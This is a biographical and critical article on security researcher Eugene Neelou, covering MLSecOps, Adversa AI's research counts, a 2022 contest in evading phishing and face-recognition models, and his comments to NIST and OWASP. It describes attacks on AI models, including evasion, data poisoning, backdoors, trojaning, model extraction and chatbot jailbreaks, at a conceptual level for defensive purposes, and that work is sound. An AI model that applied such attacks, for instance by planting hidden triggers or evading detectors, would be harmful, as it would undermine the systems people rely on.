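# Eugene Neelou: career in AI security

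## Who is Eugene Neelou, and what did he do before Adversa AI?

Eugene Neelou is a security researcher who specialises in protecting AI systems from attack. He and Alex Polyakov co-founded Adversa AI, an Israeli company that tests and defends such systems, and Neelou served as its chief technology officer (CTO). By July 2026, Adversa AI listed Polyakov as CTO, and Neelou had moved to Wallarm, a company that secures the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

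The dates up to 2019 in the career outline below come from Neelou's own slides, *Introducing MLSecOps*, for a talk in December 2022.

- 2011: he starts building security products.
- 2016: he starts using AI in those products.
- 2017: by his account, he coins the term MLSecOps, for building security into each stage of developing and running machine-learning systems.
- 2019: he turns to the security of AI itself.
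- 2021: he appears at a security conference as CTO of Adversa AI.
- 2022: he helps to organise a public contest in attacking machine-learning models, and presents MLSecOps at the online conference Conf42.
- September 2025: as Head of AI Security at Wallarm, he leads *A2AS* (2025), a proposed framework for protecting AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through software tools.

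### Attacks on machine learning, and attacks by invitation

In 2019, Neelou entered the field of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Alejandro Saucedo, an engineering director at the machine-learning company Seldon, described a standard example in VentureBeat's *Adopting MLSecOps for secure machine learning at scale*. An attacker adds a little carefully chosen noise to a picture of a stop sign. A person still sees a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software reads a different sign, such as "yield". The attacker does this without breaking into the car's computer.

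According to *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), a post by the model-testing company Robust Intelligence, two people in China got past a live face-recognition check in 2018, entered a city's tax system and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A New Jersey man fooled the face-matching software of the identity service ID.me and filed $900,000 in false unemployment claims.

On his slides, Neelou sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Manipulation, which covers the stop sign and the two frauds, means fooling a model into making wrong decisions or degrading its performance. Infection means corrupting the data a model learns from, or supplying a model that already contains a hidden flaw. Exfiltration means stealing the model or extracting private data from it.

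AI red teaming is testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, with its owner's consent. For example, a bank that lets customers log in with their faces might hire a team to try to pass as other customers using doctored photographs. The team gives the bank the photographs that worked, so the bank can fix the system before a thief finds the same gap. The term comes from cybersecurity, which names teams by colour. In *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) applied this scheme to machine learning: a yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it, and a blue team works out the defences. They expect the red team to produce a list of exploits that work on the system as it currently runs.

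Neelou helped organise a 2022 contest that opened the same exercise to outsiders. Entrants could alter a phishing page (a fake page built to steal passwords) so that a detector let it through, as long as the page still looked right in a browser. Or they could alter a photograph so that a face-recognition model identified it as a specific other person, without ruining the image. Without these conditions the tasks would be trivial, since a blank page, for example, would get past a phishing detector.

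### The years before Adversa AI

By this account, Neelou moved from using AI for security to securing AI itself between 2016 and 2019. The first includes training a model to recognise phishing pages, and the second includes asking how a phisher would get past that model. Someone who has built such detectors is reasonably well placed to ask that. But the slides list no products or employers for these years, so they contain nothing to check the dates against.

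Other biographies make larger claims but are no more specific. HITB's *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa*, a 2021 speaker page for the Hack In The Box security conference, credits him with shaping security programmes at more than 100 companies in more than 30 countries, and with more than 12 years of leading work in areas ranging from AI and research to pre-sales and support. When he won an award in December 2022, Adversa AI (2022) credited him with more than 13 years of building teams, nearly 30 research projects turned into products, and talks at more than 20 conferences. Analytics Insight's *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa AI*, a 2023 magazine profile, mentions "hundreds of companies" and "dozens of conferences".

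These figures don't quite fit together. Twelve years of leadership by 2021 would have begun in 2009 or earlier, at least two years before the first security product on his own slides, though he may be counting work outside security. Analytics Insight also credits him with "over a decade" of building enterprise security products before Adversa AI. But he was already CTO in 2021, so counting from 2011 gives about ten years at most, or eight if he stopped product work when he turned to AI security in 2019. These discrepancies aren't damning, because speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies and round the figures up. The consulting claim is the largest, and it is unverified because no client is named. No public professional profile stating his education has been found.

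### MLSecOps, stage by stage

Neelou gave his fullest account of MLSecOps in a talk at Conf42 on 1 December 2022. Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022) lists the talk as "DevSecOps for AI: Introducing MLSecOps for Software 2.0". The title borrows the term "DevSecOps", which means building security checks into every step of writing and releasing software, where companies used to inspect the product once at the end. It also borrows "Software 2.0", a name for AI as a new way of making programs, in which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a developer.

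He argues for a separate discipline because of that difference. Ordinary software fails through poor input validation, weak access control or bad configuration. A machine-learning system can fail in the same ways, but an attacker can also corrupt, deceive or steal its dataset and model. He takes two principles from DevSecOps. Security should help a project, not block it, which requires automated, repeated checks. It should also start as early as possible, so that protections accumulate over the life of the system.

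Neelou then divides that life into six stages and lists for each the team's tasks, the usual security problems and his solutions:

| Stage | Tasks | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Requirements, stakeholders, compliance | No risk assessment, threat modelling or security governance | Risk register, attack surface, security baseline |
| Collect | Understanding, preparing and packaging data | Privacy breach, unreliable sources, data poisoning | Data privacy, integrity and sanitisation |
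| Build | Building, training and packaging the model | Supply-chain risks, code vulnerabilities, non-robust learning | Model integrity, secure coding, robust learning |
| Validate | Evaluation, robustness testing, compliance checks | Bad coverage, weak scenarios, vulnerable infrastructure | Security governance, validation playbooks, secure environment |
| Deploy | Deploying, running and serving the model | Model hijacking, adversarial attacks, unrestricted access | Model authenticity, adversarial robustness, secure communications |
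| Monitor | Performance, anomaly detection, feedback loops | Lack of monitoring, analytics and resilience | Activity monitoring, analytics playbooks, detection and response |

The entries are terse, so it helps to follow one product through them, such as a model that an email company wants for flagging phishing pages.

At the planning stage the company has no data, but it can write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and how they could do it. Here the attackers are phishers, who can use the pages they write and any "this page is safe" button offered to users. Those points of contact are the attack surface. The risk register lists what could go wrong, and the baseline sets the minimum protection for every later stage.

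The "safe" button becomes a problem during collection, because a phisher who files hundreds of false reports can train the model to treat his pages as harmless. This is called data poisoning. Data integrity means being able to tell that nobody has tampered with the examples, and sanitisation means removing the suspect ones before training.

Few companies build a model from scratch, and a model from elsewhere can bring security risks. Robust Intelligence pointed out that developers store most popular models in formats such as pickle, a file type that can run arbitrary code when someone opens it. The company in the example should therefore check the file before loading it. Robust learning is a separate measure that trains the model so that small, deliberate changes to a page don't change its answer, for instance by including pages altered this way in the training data.

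The next step is validation. A detector that catches 99% of ordinary phishing pages may still miss every page designed to evade it, and an average over ordinary pages would not show this. A validation playbook could be a fixed set of attacks that each new version has to withstand. Robust Intelligence recommended adding such tests to the release process, so that a model that isn't robust enough fails the release checks, as buggy code does.

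Once the detector is live, an attacker might swap it for another model (hijacking) or send it page after page to learn how it decides. To guard against a swap, the company confirms that the running model is the one it released (model authenticity). It also limits access to make probing harder. At the monitoring stage, it watches for probing that gets through anyway, such as the burst of nearly identical pages that someone looking for a gap would send. Across all six stages, Neelou adds security for the team's workspaces and for the pipelines that carry data and models between stages.

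This is a sensible checklist but not a tested method, since the slides contain no tools, thresholds, costs or before-and-after results. The problems and solutions are also loosely paired in places. For example, security governance is missing at the planning stage and appears as a solution only at validation.

His closing points go further than the pipeline supports, including the claim that traditional cybersecurity solutions "don't help". Secure coding, secure communications and activity monitoring are all traditional cybersecurity, and all are on his own list. Saucedo argued nearly the opposite in VentureBeat, saying that the risks he discussed need no new technology and that firms can reduce them with existing staff and processes, such as tiered access permissions and regular checks of outside code. The most systematic evidence supports a position between the two. *Security Risks and Best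 Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) identifies 15 risks and 27 recommended practices in securing MLOps (the routine of deploying and maintaining machine-learning models), based on 13 sources selected from a search of academic papers and practitioners' articles. Some of the risks are familiar threats with established remedies, while others are specific to machine learning and mostly concern the handling of data and models. Neelou's last takeaway, that a company must secure the entire AI system and not only the model, fits this finding much better than his dismissal of traditional tools.

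### Did he coin the word?

Neelou states on his slides that he coined "MLSecOps" in 2017. The clearest repetition of this claim is in a Robust Intelligence post from February 2023, which gives the same year. Its author calls Neelou a colleague, had organised the 2022 contest with him and Zoltan Balazs, and refers readers to Neelou's work for the details. The post came out eleven weeks after the Conf42 talk and offers no document from 2017. The author most likely got the date from Neelou, so it is hard to treat the post as independent confirmation. Analytics Insight counts him among the field's pioneers but does not say he coined the term.

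Neelou's own company was oddly quiet about the coinage. In June 2022, Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 23* (2022) summarised Saucedo's article and described MLSecOps as a "relatively new specialization" that professionals were creating, but did not mention Neelou, the company's CTO. The omission may mean little, since the digest was summarising someone else's piece. But the company's notice of the Conf42 talk and its award announcement three weeks after the talk also leave out the coinage. Adversa AI advertised several "world firsts", so one would expect it to mention this one too.

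The earliest dated uses of "MLSecOps" found so far are later than 2017 and by other people. The first is in NTT DATA's *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (2020), posted on the IT services company's site on 22 May. The post says "I introduce the 'MLSecOps'" and sets out a short framework for data preparation, training and live operation. It includes several measures that Neelou later listed, such as filtering poisoned data, testing models against attacks, and checking the running model's digital fingerprint in case someone has replaced the model. In October 2021 Kalin and colleagues also wrote that they "introduce" MLSecOps. Neither text mentions Neelou.

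None of this refutes Neelou's claim, though. He could have used the term in 2017 in a meeting, an internal document or a talk that has since vanished, and later writers would have had no way of knowing. The term is also easy to invent. By 2017, DevSecOps was established enough for Myrbakken and Colomo-Palacios to publish a literature review on it, and anyone could have replaced "Dev" with "ML". Several people probably did so independently. So far, no slide, post or message from 2017 containing the term has surfaced. Until one does, the claim rests on Neelou's own account, and the evidence supports only the weaker statement that he was an early promoter of the idea.

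Others did much to spread the term. In March 2023 Protect AI, a Seattle start-up, launched an online MLSecOps community with weekly podcasts and a discussion forum (Protect AI, 2023). Its investor Salesforce Ventures called the firm "the pioneers of MLSecOps", although it was founded only in 2022. A year after the community's launch, Calefato and colleagues still found no agreed definition. Practitioners seemed to prefer "MLSecOps", while the one academic definition in their sample used "SecMLOps". By August 2025 OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, had used the practitioners' term in the title of a guide, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025).

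## What did he do and argue at Adversa AI?

Neelou promoted MLSecOps while running the technical side of Adversa AI, which began as a research and advisory firm. Neelou and Polyakov's *The History of Adversarial AI*, the slides for a 2021 conference talk, describes one early job. A smart-home company wanted to add face recognition and needed to know which supplier's system was most reliable. Adversa AI's testers fooled the systems with physical disguises. Adversa AI later turned its testing into software. By June 2025, Startupim's *Adversa AI* (2025), an entry in an Israeli company directory, described the product as a platform for red teaming generative AI, still in beta, and listed four employees at the firm.

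The slides list Polyakov as founder and chief executive and Neelou as co-founder and CTO. According to Analytics Insight, Neelou led the company's internal research and its work with outside partners, and focused on turning attack research into products. Polyakov did most of the talking to the press.

### The founding date and the claim to be first

The founders began their work before the company was registered. Neelou dates his move into AI security to 2019. When Adversa AI released its first large report in April 2021, he said the team had started the project more than a year earlier, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI industry alarmingly unprepared for real-world attacks*. Adversa AI Ltd was registered on 25 November 2021, according to the register data on Startupim. Polyakov explained in an interview, summarised by Adversa AI, that it started as a research lab and later became a company.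 2021 is therefore a fair founding year, although the report and the first talks preceded the company's registration.

The claim that Adversa AI was the "first AI red teaming startup" is harder to settle. SANS (2022), a cybersecurity training organisation, published a similar claim, calling it the "world-first vulnerability research company focused on mission-critical AI systems". The founders' own 2021 slides count against a broad reading of the claim. They date the first "trusted AI" consultancies and startups to 2018 and list Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the organisations with AI red teams by 2020. Neither entry rules the claim out, because trusted AI is a wider category than red teaming and the red teams belonged to large organisations. Adversa AI was clearly early, but whether it was first depends on how narrowly the category is defined, and no independent list of early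 firms has been found to check the claim against.

### Counting papers

Polyakov and Neelou published Adversa AI's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI* on 21 April 2021. They collected 1,932 papers on adversarial machine learning from arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, and counted each paper in the year it first appeared there. They included papers on malicious attacks and defences against them. They left out papers that use the same techniques for harmless purposes, such as explaining a model's decisions, and papers on general reliability or the control of superintelligent AI.

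| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 56 | 218 | 617 | 1,002 |

The yearly figures add up to the stated total, and just over half of the papers date from 2019. The provisional figure for 2020 was more than 1,500. Some press coverage misreported these numbers. Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* assigned the 1,500 to 2019. Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* gave 3,500 papers for the last two years of the period, although 3,500 is roughly the total for all eleven years.

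Polyakov and Neelou then sorted the papers by subject. Attacks made up 49%, defences 47%, and surveys and tools the rest. Computer vision accounted for 65% of the AI areas under attack, data analytics for 18%, language for 13% and autonomous systems for 4%. Image classification was the most attacked application at 43%, followed by face recognition at 7%. The attacker's goal was manipulation in 83% of attacks, infection in about 10% and exfiltration in 8%. Neelou later used the same three categories on his MLSecOps slides. The United States contributed 47% of the research and China 13.5%, though Polyakov and Neelou expected China's real output to be significantly higher than their method could detect.

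The authors said their main aim was to show what interested researchers, and the figures are decent evidence of that but poor evidence of what criminals were doing. The authors point out that researchers favor images because they are easier to attack and the result is easy to see, so the 13% share for language didn't mean that language systems were safe. Within a few years, the company's best-known research was about chatbots. The growth is also hard to interpret without a total for machine learning as a whole, which was expanding quickly too.

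The authors classified defence papers but did not test the defences, so the statement that there were "almost no efficient defenses" does not come from the count. They also scored industries for "transferable risk", from 41% to 97%, using their own "expert matching".

Biometric Update noted that the report relied on the team's "expert opinions" and was part of the company's marketing. But its journalist misread the count of papers, as is easy to do, describing shares of research as shares of "exploits" and writing about the industries "most attractive to criminals".

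The report lists six real events as "AI security incidents", but half of them involve no attacker. The retailer Target predicted customers' pregnancies from their purchases, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a stopped van, and an LG home robot stopped responding during a demonstration. Two others fit the label well. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and protesters in Hong Kong disguised their faces to defeat face recognition. In the sixth, outsiders identified Netflix customers in data released for research, which is an attack on a dataset, not a model. It's odd that the report uses ordinary reliability failures as examples of security incidents after excluding them from its count of papers.

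Neelou was more careful when Dark Reading asked him about real attacks, saying they were not yet numerous but had happened and would become more frequent. He also predicted an "explosion" that would make them "as common as spam or ransomware". He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to check. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security vendor Trend Micro, counted 2,130 publicly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. That count doesn't measure attacks, though, since many vulnerabilities never lead to one.

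### The talks of 2021

The same research was the basis for a year of conference talks. Polyakov and Neelou gave a half-hour version at Hack In The Box (HITB) on 27 May 2021, five weeks after the report. Their slides replaced the LG robot and the Target story with better examples, such as the evasion of Cylance's AI malware detector and the poisoning of a dataset at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The slides also list more than 100 projects for Neelou, while HITB's speaker page lists more than 100 companies. They mention a former job as director of security research and data science but don't name the employer.

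In August he gave a solo talk, "The Real History of Adversarial Machine Learning", at the AI Village, the AI section of the hacker convention DEF CON. The AI Village programme lists it as an hour-long talk on the Saturday, but Adversa AI's *Adversa at DEFCON AI Village 2021* (2021) gives the date as 5 August, a Thursday. He gave another version in October, according to Adversa AI's *The History of Hacking AI Systems Talk at Hacktivity*.

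The word "real" in the title has some justification. Polyakov and Neelou start their history in 2004, with early work on fooling classifiers simpler than deep neural networks, and trace the underlying ideas to the early 1990s. Many people date the field to 2014, when researchers showed that small changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. *AML*, a survey of the field by Tekeste et al. (2026), also calls the 2014 date a widespread misconception.

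### The 2022 contest

Neelou organised the 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition with Zoltan Balazs of the security company CUJO AI and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, who later wrote the post crediting Neelou with the word "MLSecOps". The competition was the fourth in its series and the first to include face recognition, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). Balazs led preparation of the phishing track, and Neelou's red team prepared the face-recognition track. Entrants had from 12 August to 23 September to fool the face-recognition model with photographs of ten celebrities, as Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems* reported.

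The model did badly. The winner, Alexander Meinke, scored 89.9999 out of 90 for how confidently the model accepted the false identity, and even the sixth-place entrant scored 89.03, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022). Neelou concluded that the contest had shown AI algorithms to be "vulnerable by design".

That is a lot to conclude from one model built for a competition. The entrants had six weeks, could see how close each attempt came, and faced no penalty for failing. Together they sent millions of requests, which a bank would presumably notice. But the pair in third place, Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner, needed as few as about eight requests for a successful attack, so a cap on attempts might not have stopped them.

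Neelou also made claims about commercial systems. In CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022), he said his red team had "never seen a non-vulnerable ML model" or device for face recognition. He told IEEE Spectrum that some of the best vendors showed "little to no security" against altered inputs. These remarks may well be right, and they matter more than the contest because they concern products in use. But he didn't name the vendors or include test results, so outsiders can't check the claims.

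### "Vulnerable by design"

This phrase sums up Neelou's main argument in these years, and he and his company gave several reasons for it. An ordinary program can reject bad input fairly easily, as when a date field refuses letters. A vision system has to accept almost any picture, and a malicious picture may look just like a harmless one. Companies also build on outside models and datasets, which Neelou said they often don't audit or can't harden. Anderson added in his Robust Intelligence post that an engineer can find and correct a few faulty lines of code, but no tool can cut a single flaw out of a trained model.

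Neelou often paired the phrase with a comparison to the 1990s. In a statement published by Adversa AI in December 2022, he said that most technology companies would soon become AI companies, much as traditional businesses once had to go online. He also said that AI was about as secure as software had been in the 1990s, "which is terrifying".

The two ideas are in tension. Software in the 1990s was insecure largely because companies neglected security, and it improved when they added routine patching and testing. If AI is in the same position, better habits will fix much of the problem. If its flaws come from the way models learn and nobody can patch them, the comparison is too hopeful. The contest suggests an answer in between. Adversa AI had hardened its model against attack, which defeated the method that one entrant, Ryan Reeves, had brought, but he then found another that worked. Hardening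 made an attack more difficult without preventing it. This supports a weaker claim than "vulnerable by design", namely that models are insecure by default and defences help only up to a point.

Critics of the research Neelou relied on make the more serious objection that fooling a model in a laboratory doesn't show that a criminal would bother, or that it is the easiest way to attack a system. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review for the UK government, covered 415 documents, including 323 academic papers, and found that academics usually test their methods in laboratories "with unrealistic threat models". Anderson himself co-wrote a 2022 paper called "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", which Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists among the results of a research seminar. (Gradients are the calculations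 that show an attacker which small changes to an input will most affect a model's answer.) *AI/ML Security Is Broken Without Realistic Adversarial Testing* makes a similar complaint about the testing industry, arguing that most such testing is "disconnected from the real world".

The objection is weakest for systems that protect money or identity. The face-recognition frauds in China and New Jersey show that criminals will attack a model when they can make money by getting past it. The objection is much stronger against Neelou's wider statement in 2022 that most types of AI system are vulnerable by design and open to hacking, because attackers have no reason to target many models. One of the outside experts quoted in his 2021 report made this point, advising companies to start from a realistic threat model because "not all AI systems are equal targets".

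Neelou also had a commercial interest in the argument, since Adversa AI sold the remedy. In its review of the contest, the company advised businesses to red-team their models before release and to hire specialists. The 2021 report forecast that the AI security market would reach $2 billion to $6 billion by 2025. It introduced Oliver Rochford, one of its seemingly independent experts, as a researcher and former Gartner analyst, but Help Net Security identified him as an adviser to Adversa AI. None of this makes the argument wrong, but Anderson's employer also sold model testing, so he wasn't a disinterested supporter either.

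### Chatbots, and an award

Adversa AI got most of its later press for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to produce material that its maker has blocked. None of the jailbreak work found so far names Neelou, though he was still CTO in 2023 and may have contributed without credit. A 2025 version of Adversa AI's home page collected its press coverage. In their jailbreak stories, WIRED and MIT Technology Review named Polyakov, and TechCrunch credited only the company. Neelou appears once in the collection, for his 2021 comment to Dark Reading.

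Adversa AI announced in December 2022 that Neelou was "a Researcher of the Year" in the SANS Difference Makers Awards, and SANS's list of winners confirms it. Each category had two winners. Neelou was the Committee Winner, and Sharon Brizinov, who directed security research at the industrial security firm Claroty, was the Community Winner. Adversa AI's announcement doesn't mention Brizinov. SANS's citation praises Neelou for "pioneering a new direction in cybersecurity" and likens Adversa AI to "OpenAI for Infosec". Some other citations on the list are plainly in the nominators' own words, so this one may also come from a nomination, and it is weak support for the claim that the company was a world first.

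### His departure

Neelou left Adversa AI between 2023, when Analytics Insight profiled him as its CTO, and September 2025, when he was at Wallarm. Startupim's June 2025 entry lists only Polyakov, as co-founder and chief executive. Neelou might already have left by then, but the entry leaves out most of the four-person firm, so it doesn't narrow the date much. No announcement of his departure or stated reason for it has turned up.

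By late 2026, Adversa AI's *About Us* listed Polyakov, now CTO, and Daniel Rubinstein, the chief executive, as its two co-founders. The page does not mention Neelou, although the company called him a co-founder in 2021 and 2022. The company's main product has also changed. In October 2026, Adversa AI (2026) launched a platform that blocks attacks on coding agents (AI agents that write and run software) as they happen, and advertised "five years of offensive research" behind it. Neelou was CTO for at least the first two of those years.

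## What did he ask standards bodies to change?

While he was CTO of Adversa AI, Neelou sent two sets of comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was writing a guide to managing AI risks. In 2023 he joined a volunteer project at OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used security guidance.

### How NIST wrote its framework

The guide, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, which can include switching the system off. Each function breaks down into numbered entries, most of them a sentence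 or two long. NIST took public comments on a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. It wrote that all this informed the final version, but it did not link particular changes to particular people. A match between a request and the final text is therefore weak evidence that the request had any effect.

### The 2021 submission

Neelou and Polyakov (2021), in *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176*, answered the request for information on 14 September 2021, a day before the deadline. They introduced themselves by referring to Adversa AI's April 2021 report and attached two diagrams from it. Their requests are in the attachment they titled *Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF*.

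Neelou and Polyakov argued that companies often mismanage AI risks because they don't know about them. They wanted NIST to list risk awareness as a prerequisite, with training for everyone on an AI project, not only the engineers. The final framework comes close to this. Under entry GOVERN 2.2, an organisation's staff and partners receive training in AI risk management, and NIST expected most users to put the govern function in place before the others. The training entry was already in the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). But Neelou and Polyakov pointed out that such training is routine in cybersecurity, so NIST could easily have arrived at it without them.

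They also wanted the framework to cover a system's whole life, from the first ideas and prototypes to maintenance, as a regular process with incident response plans and suitable tools. NIST did this too, and also covered the safe retirement of old systems. NIST adapted its diagram of the AI lifecycle from one by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, so in this case the documented source is the OECD rather than Adversa AI.

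Their most original proposal concerned vocabulary. People used terms such as "robust" and "transparent" loosely, they wrote, and often interchangeably. They suggested nine principles in three groups:

- Reliable AI, for normal conditions: robustness, accountability and transparency.
- Resilient AI, for conditions of attack: security, privacy and safety.
- Responsible AI, for compliance with social norms: fairness, ethics and sustainability.

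The groups were meant to match the way companies are organised, because teams with very different skills manage these risks. A manager would then know which team should handle a problem. Suppose a bank's lending model starts approving loans it should refuse. The engineers should handle it if the model is making errors on an unfamiliar kind of applicant, the security team if applicants have learned to trick the model, and the compliance team if the model favours one ethnic group.

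The scheme doesn't fully meet its own criterion. It puts safety in the group for attacks, but Neelou and Polyakov defined safety as preventing harm to living beings or the environment, which need not involve an attacker. For example, a self-driving car that brakes too late on a wet road is unsafe, and the engineers responsible for reliability should fix it.

NIST settled on seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. As requested, it defined the terms, often by quoting international standards, and explained how some of the similar ones differ. It did not group the characteristics by team. It wrote that they affect one another, so that making a model easier to interpret can reduce privacy, and that dealing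 with them one at a time won't make a system trustworthy. That is a fair objection to dividing them among teams, since each team might see only one side of a trade-off. NIST addressed the practical problem in a separate entry on documenting who is responsible for what.

### The 2022 comments: someone is trying to cause the failure

NIST released the second draft on 18 August 2022 and took comments until 29 September. This time Neelou wrote alone and only about security. In *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft*, he argued that security is unlike the other risks on NIST's list because it involves people motivated to compromise the system.

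The difference affects how a company estimates risk. If a car's camera misreads one stop sign in 100,000 by accident, the errors are scattered, and the company can estimate the harm from past driving. An attacker who knows how to cause the misreading can choose the junction and the moment, and can repeat it, so the accident rate is a poor measure of the danger. All three of Neelou's requests follow from this.

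He first asked NIST to give threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) its own entry under MAP 1, the category for establishing a system's context. He wrote that the entries there "barely include motivated threat actors". He was right about the draft, whose seven entries covered matters such as intended purpose, business value and risk tolerance. NIST cut the entries to six in the final version, and none mentions an attacker.

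NIST gave no reason, but it had set out to list outcomes without prescribing how to reach them, and threat modelling is a method. Neelou still had a point. Another entry, MAP 5.1, covers how likely each harm is, and the evidence it lists includes expected use, past uses and public incident reports. A new kind of attack may not show up in any of these. In February 2024, the AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) was still asking NIST for guidance on threat modelling, which it called an essential activity.

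### The request for adversarial testing

Neelou's second request was to extend MEASURE 2.7, the entry on testing security. He wanted tests to be based on the threat model, to cover the modification, infection and exfiltration of AI systems, and to produce "actionable security metrics". He also wanted the testers to have expertise in both machine learning and exploiting vulnerabilities.

NIST's final entry is no more detailed than the draft. In the August draft, an organisation evaluates resilience and security "regularly" and documents the results. In January NIST dropped "regularly" and added that the risks are those "identified in the MAP function". The addition was almost certainly a general edit, because NIST put the same phrase into most of the neighbouring entries, including those on fairness and environmental impact, though it looks a little like Neelou's idea that testing should follow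 from threat modelling.

NIST gives more detailed advice on testing outside the framework. Its companion Playbook of suggested actions includes red-team exercises and security metrics for this entry, according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*. The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) also lists separate projects on adversarial machine learning and on Dioptra, NIST's software for testing AI models.

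Neelou recommended his own company's list, the "Adversa Top 10 AI Vulnerabilities", as a baseline for the tests. The table groups the list's entries by what the attacker gains, with each entry's position in brackets.

| Gain | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the system's behaviour | Evasion (1) | A crafted input produces the decision the attacker wants |
| | Backdooring (4) | Poisoned training data plants a hidden trigger, and the system otherwise works normally |
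| | Trojaning (7) | Tampering with the system itself, or spreading a tampered version, plants the hidden behaviour |
| | Reprogramming (10) | The attacker repurposes the system for a task its owner did not intend |
| Disruption | Poisoning (2) | Malicious training data makes decisions unreliable |
| | Resource exhaustion (9) | The attacker makes the system use far more resources than normal, so that it slows or stops |
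| Private data | Membership inference (3) | The attacker learns about a particular record in the training data |
| | Attribute inference (6) | The system's public outputs give away hidden characteristics of the data |
| | Model inversion (8) | The attacker works back from outputs to secret inputs |
| Knowledge of the model | Model extraction (5) | Repeated queries expose how the model works inside |

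Neelou called the list "unbiased and science-based" and said it came from an analysis of 5,000 academic works. That sample is broad, but like the company's 2021 count of papers, it reflects what researchers study rather than what criminals do. He didn't explain in his comments how the company ranked the attacks. Some definitions are also loose for a testing baseline. Researchers normally use "membership inference" to mean finding out whether a record was in the training data, while Neelou described it as revealing the record's characteristics.

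Adversa AI sold this kind of testing, so he had an obvious conflict of interest. For threat modelling, he had pointed NIST to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by a non-profit organisation, and he could have chosen a similar source here. But he disclosed his position at the top of the comments, and the rules allowed him to offer the list because NIST had invited companies to contribute free resources to the Playbook and its planned online resource centre. NIST also warned that inclusion would not be an endorsement.

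The final framework does not mention the list. NIST did write in an appendix that existing guidance did not fully address evasion, model extraction, membership inference and attacks on availability, all of which have counterparts in the Adversa Top 10. These were already common subjects in the research literature, so the overlap is not evidence that the list influenced NIST. On 24 March 2025 NIST published its own report classifying attacks on machine learning and standardising their names, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The attacks NIST lists include evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. A company looking for a neutral baseline would now probably start with that report.

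### The Cybersecurity Framework

Finally, Neelou asked NIST to give AI security its own lifecycle inside the AI RMF, tied to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), an older guide to protecting computer systems and recovering from attacks. He wanted NIST to do this by expanding the manage function, and he offered a sample from Adversa AI that applied the CSF to AI. The change would also help companies fit MLSecOps, the practice he was promoting, into their ordinary security work.

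The final framework has no separate security lifecycle. NIST wrote that CSF guidelines apply to the security of AI and that organisations "may consider" using the CSF alongside the AI RMF, which is much looser than the synchronisation Neelou wanted. NIST also advised companies to treat AI risks together with other risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, because it is more efficient. Neelou would presumably have agreed about efficiency, since he wanted the two frameworks connected, but a separate lifecycle for AI security adds another process to run.

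His request looks better in light of what NIST did later. By April 2025 NIST was working on a guide that applies the CSF to AI, and the programme in its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025) included a discussion of how the CSF and the AI RMF might fit together. NIST then released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which follows the structure of the CSF and covers both protecting AI systems and using AI for defence. This is the closest match to anything he asked for in 2022, although it is not part of the AI RMF. The project's web page, which by June 2026 was titled *Cyber SI Profile* (for "Super Intelligence"), attributes the idea to discussions with "many in the cybersecurity community" and names nobody. There is no evidence that NIST got the idea from Neelou.

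By June 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", so a later edition could still include threat modelling.

### Did he co-author the OWASP Top 10?

Neelou's part in OWASP's list of the main security risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs) is much better documented. Wallarm said in a 2025 press release, published by MarTech Series as *Wallarm Leads Development of New A2AS Standard for Agentic AI Security*, that he had "co-authored the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Security". Neelou (2024) made the same claim in *Gentle Introduction to LLM Security*, the slides for a conference talk, and dated the work to 2023.

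Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote the first version of the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. For version 1.0, he led a core team of 15 and more than 100 other active contributors. OWASP lists Neelou as an "Expert" on the core team, whose members it says played "especially key roles" in that version. It also lists him as a contributor to version 0.9, released in July 2023, and version 1.1, released that October.

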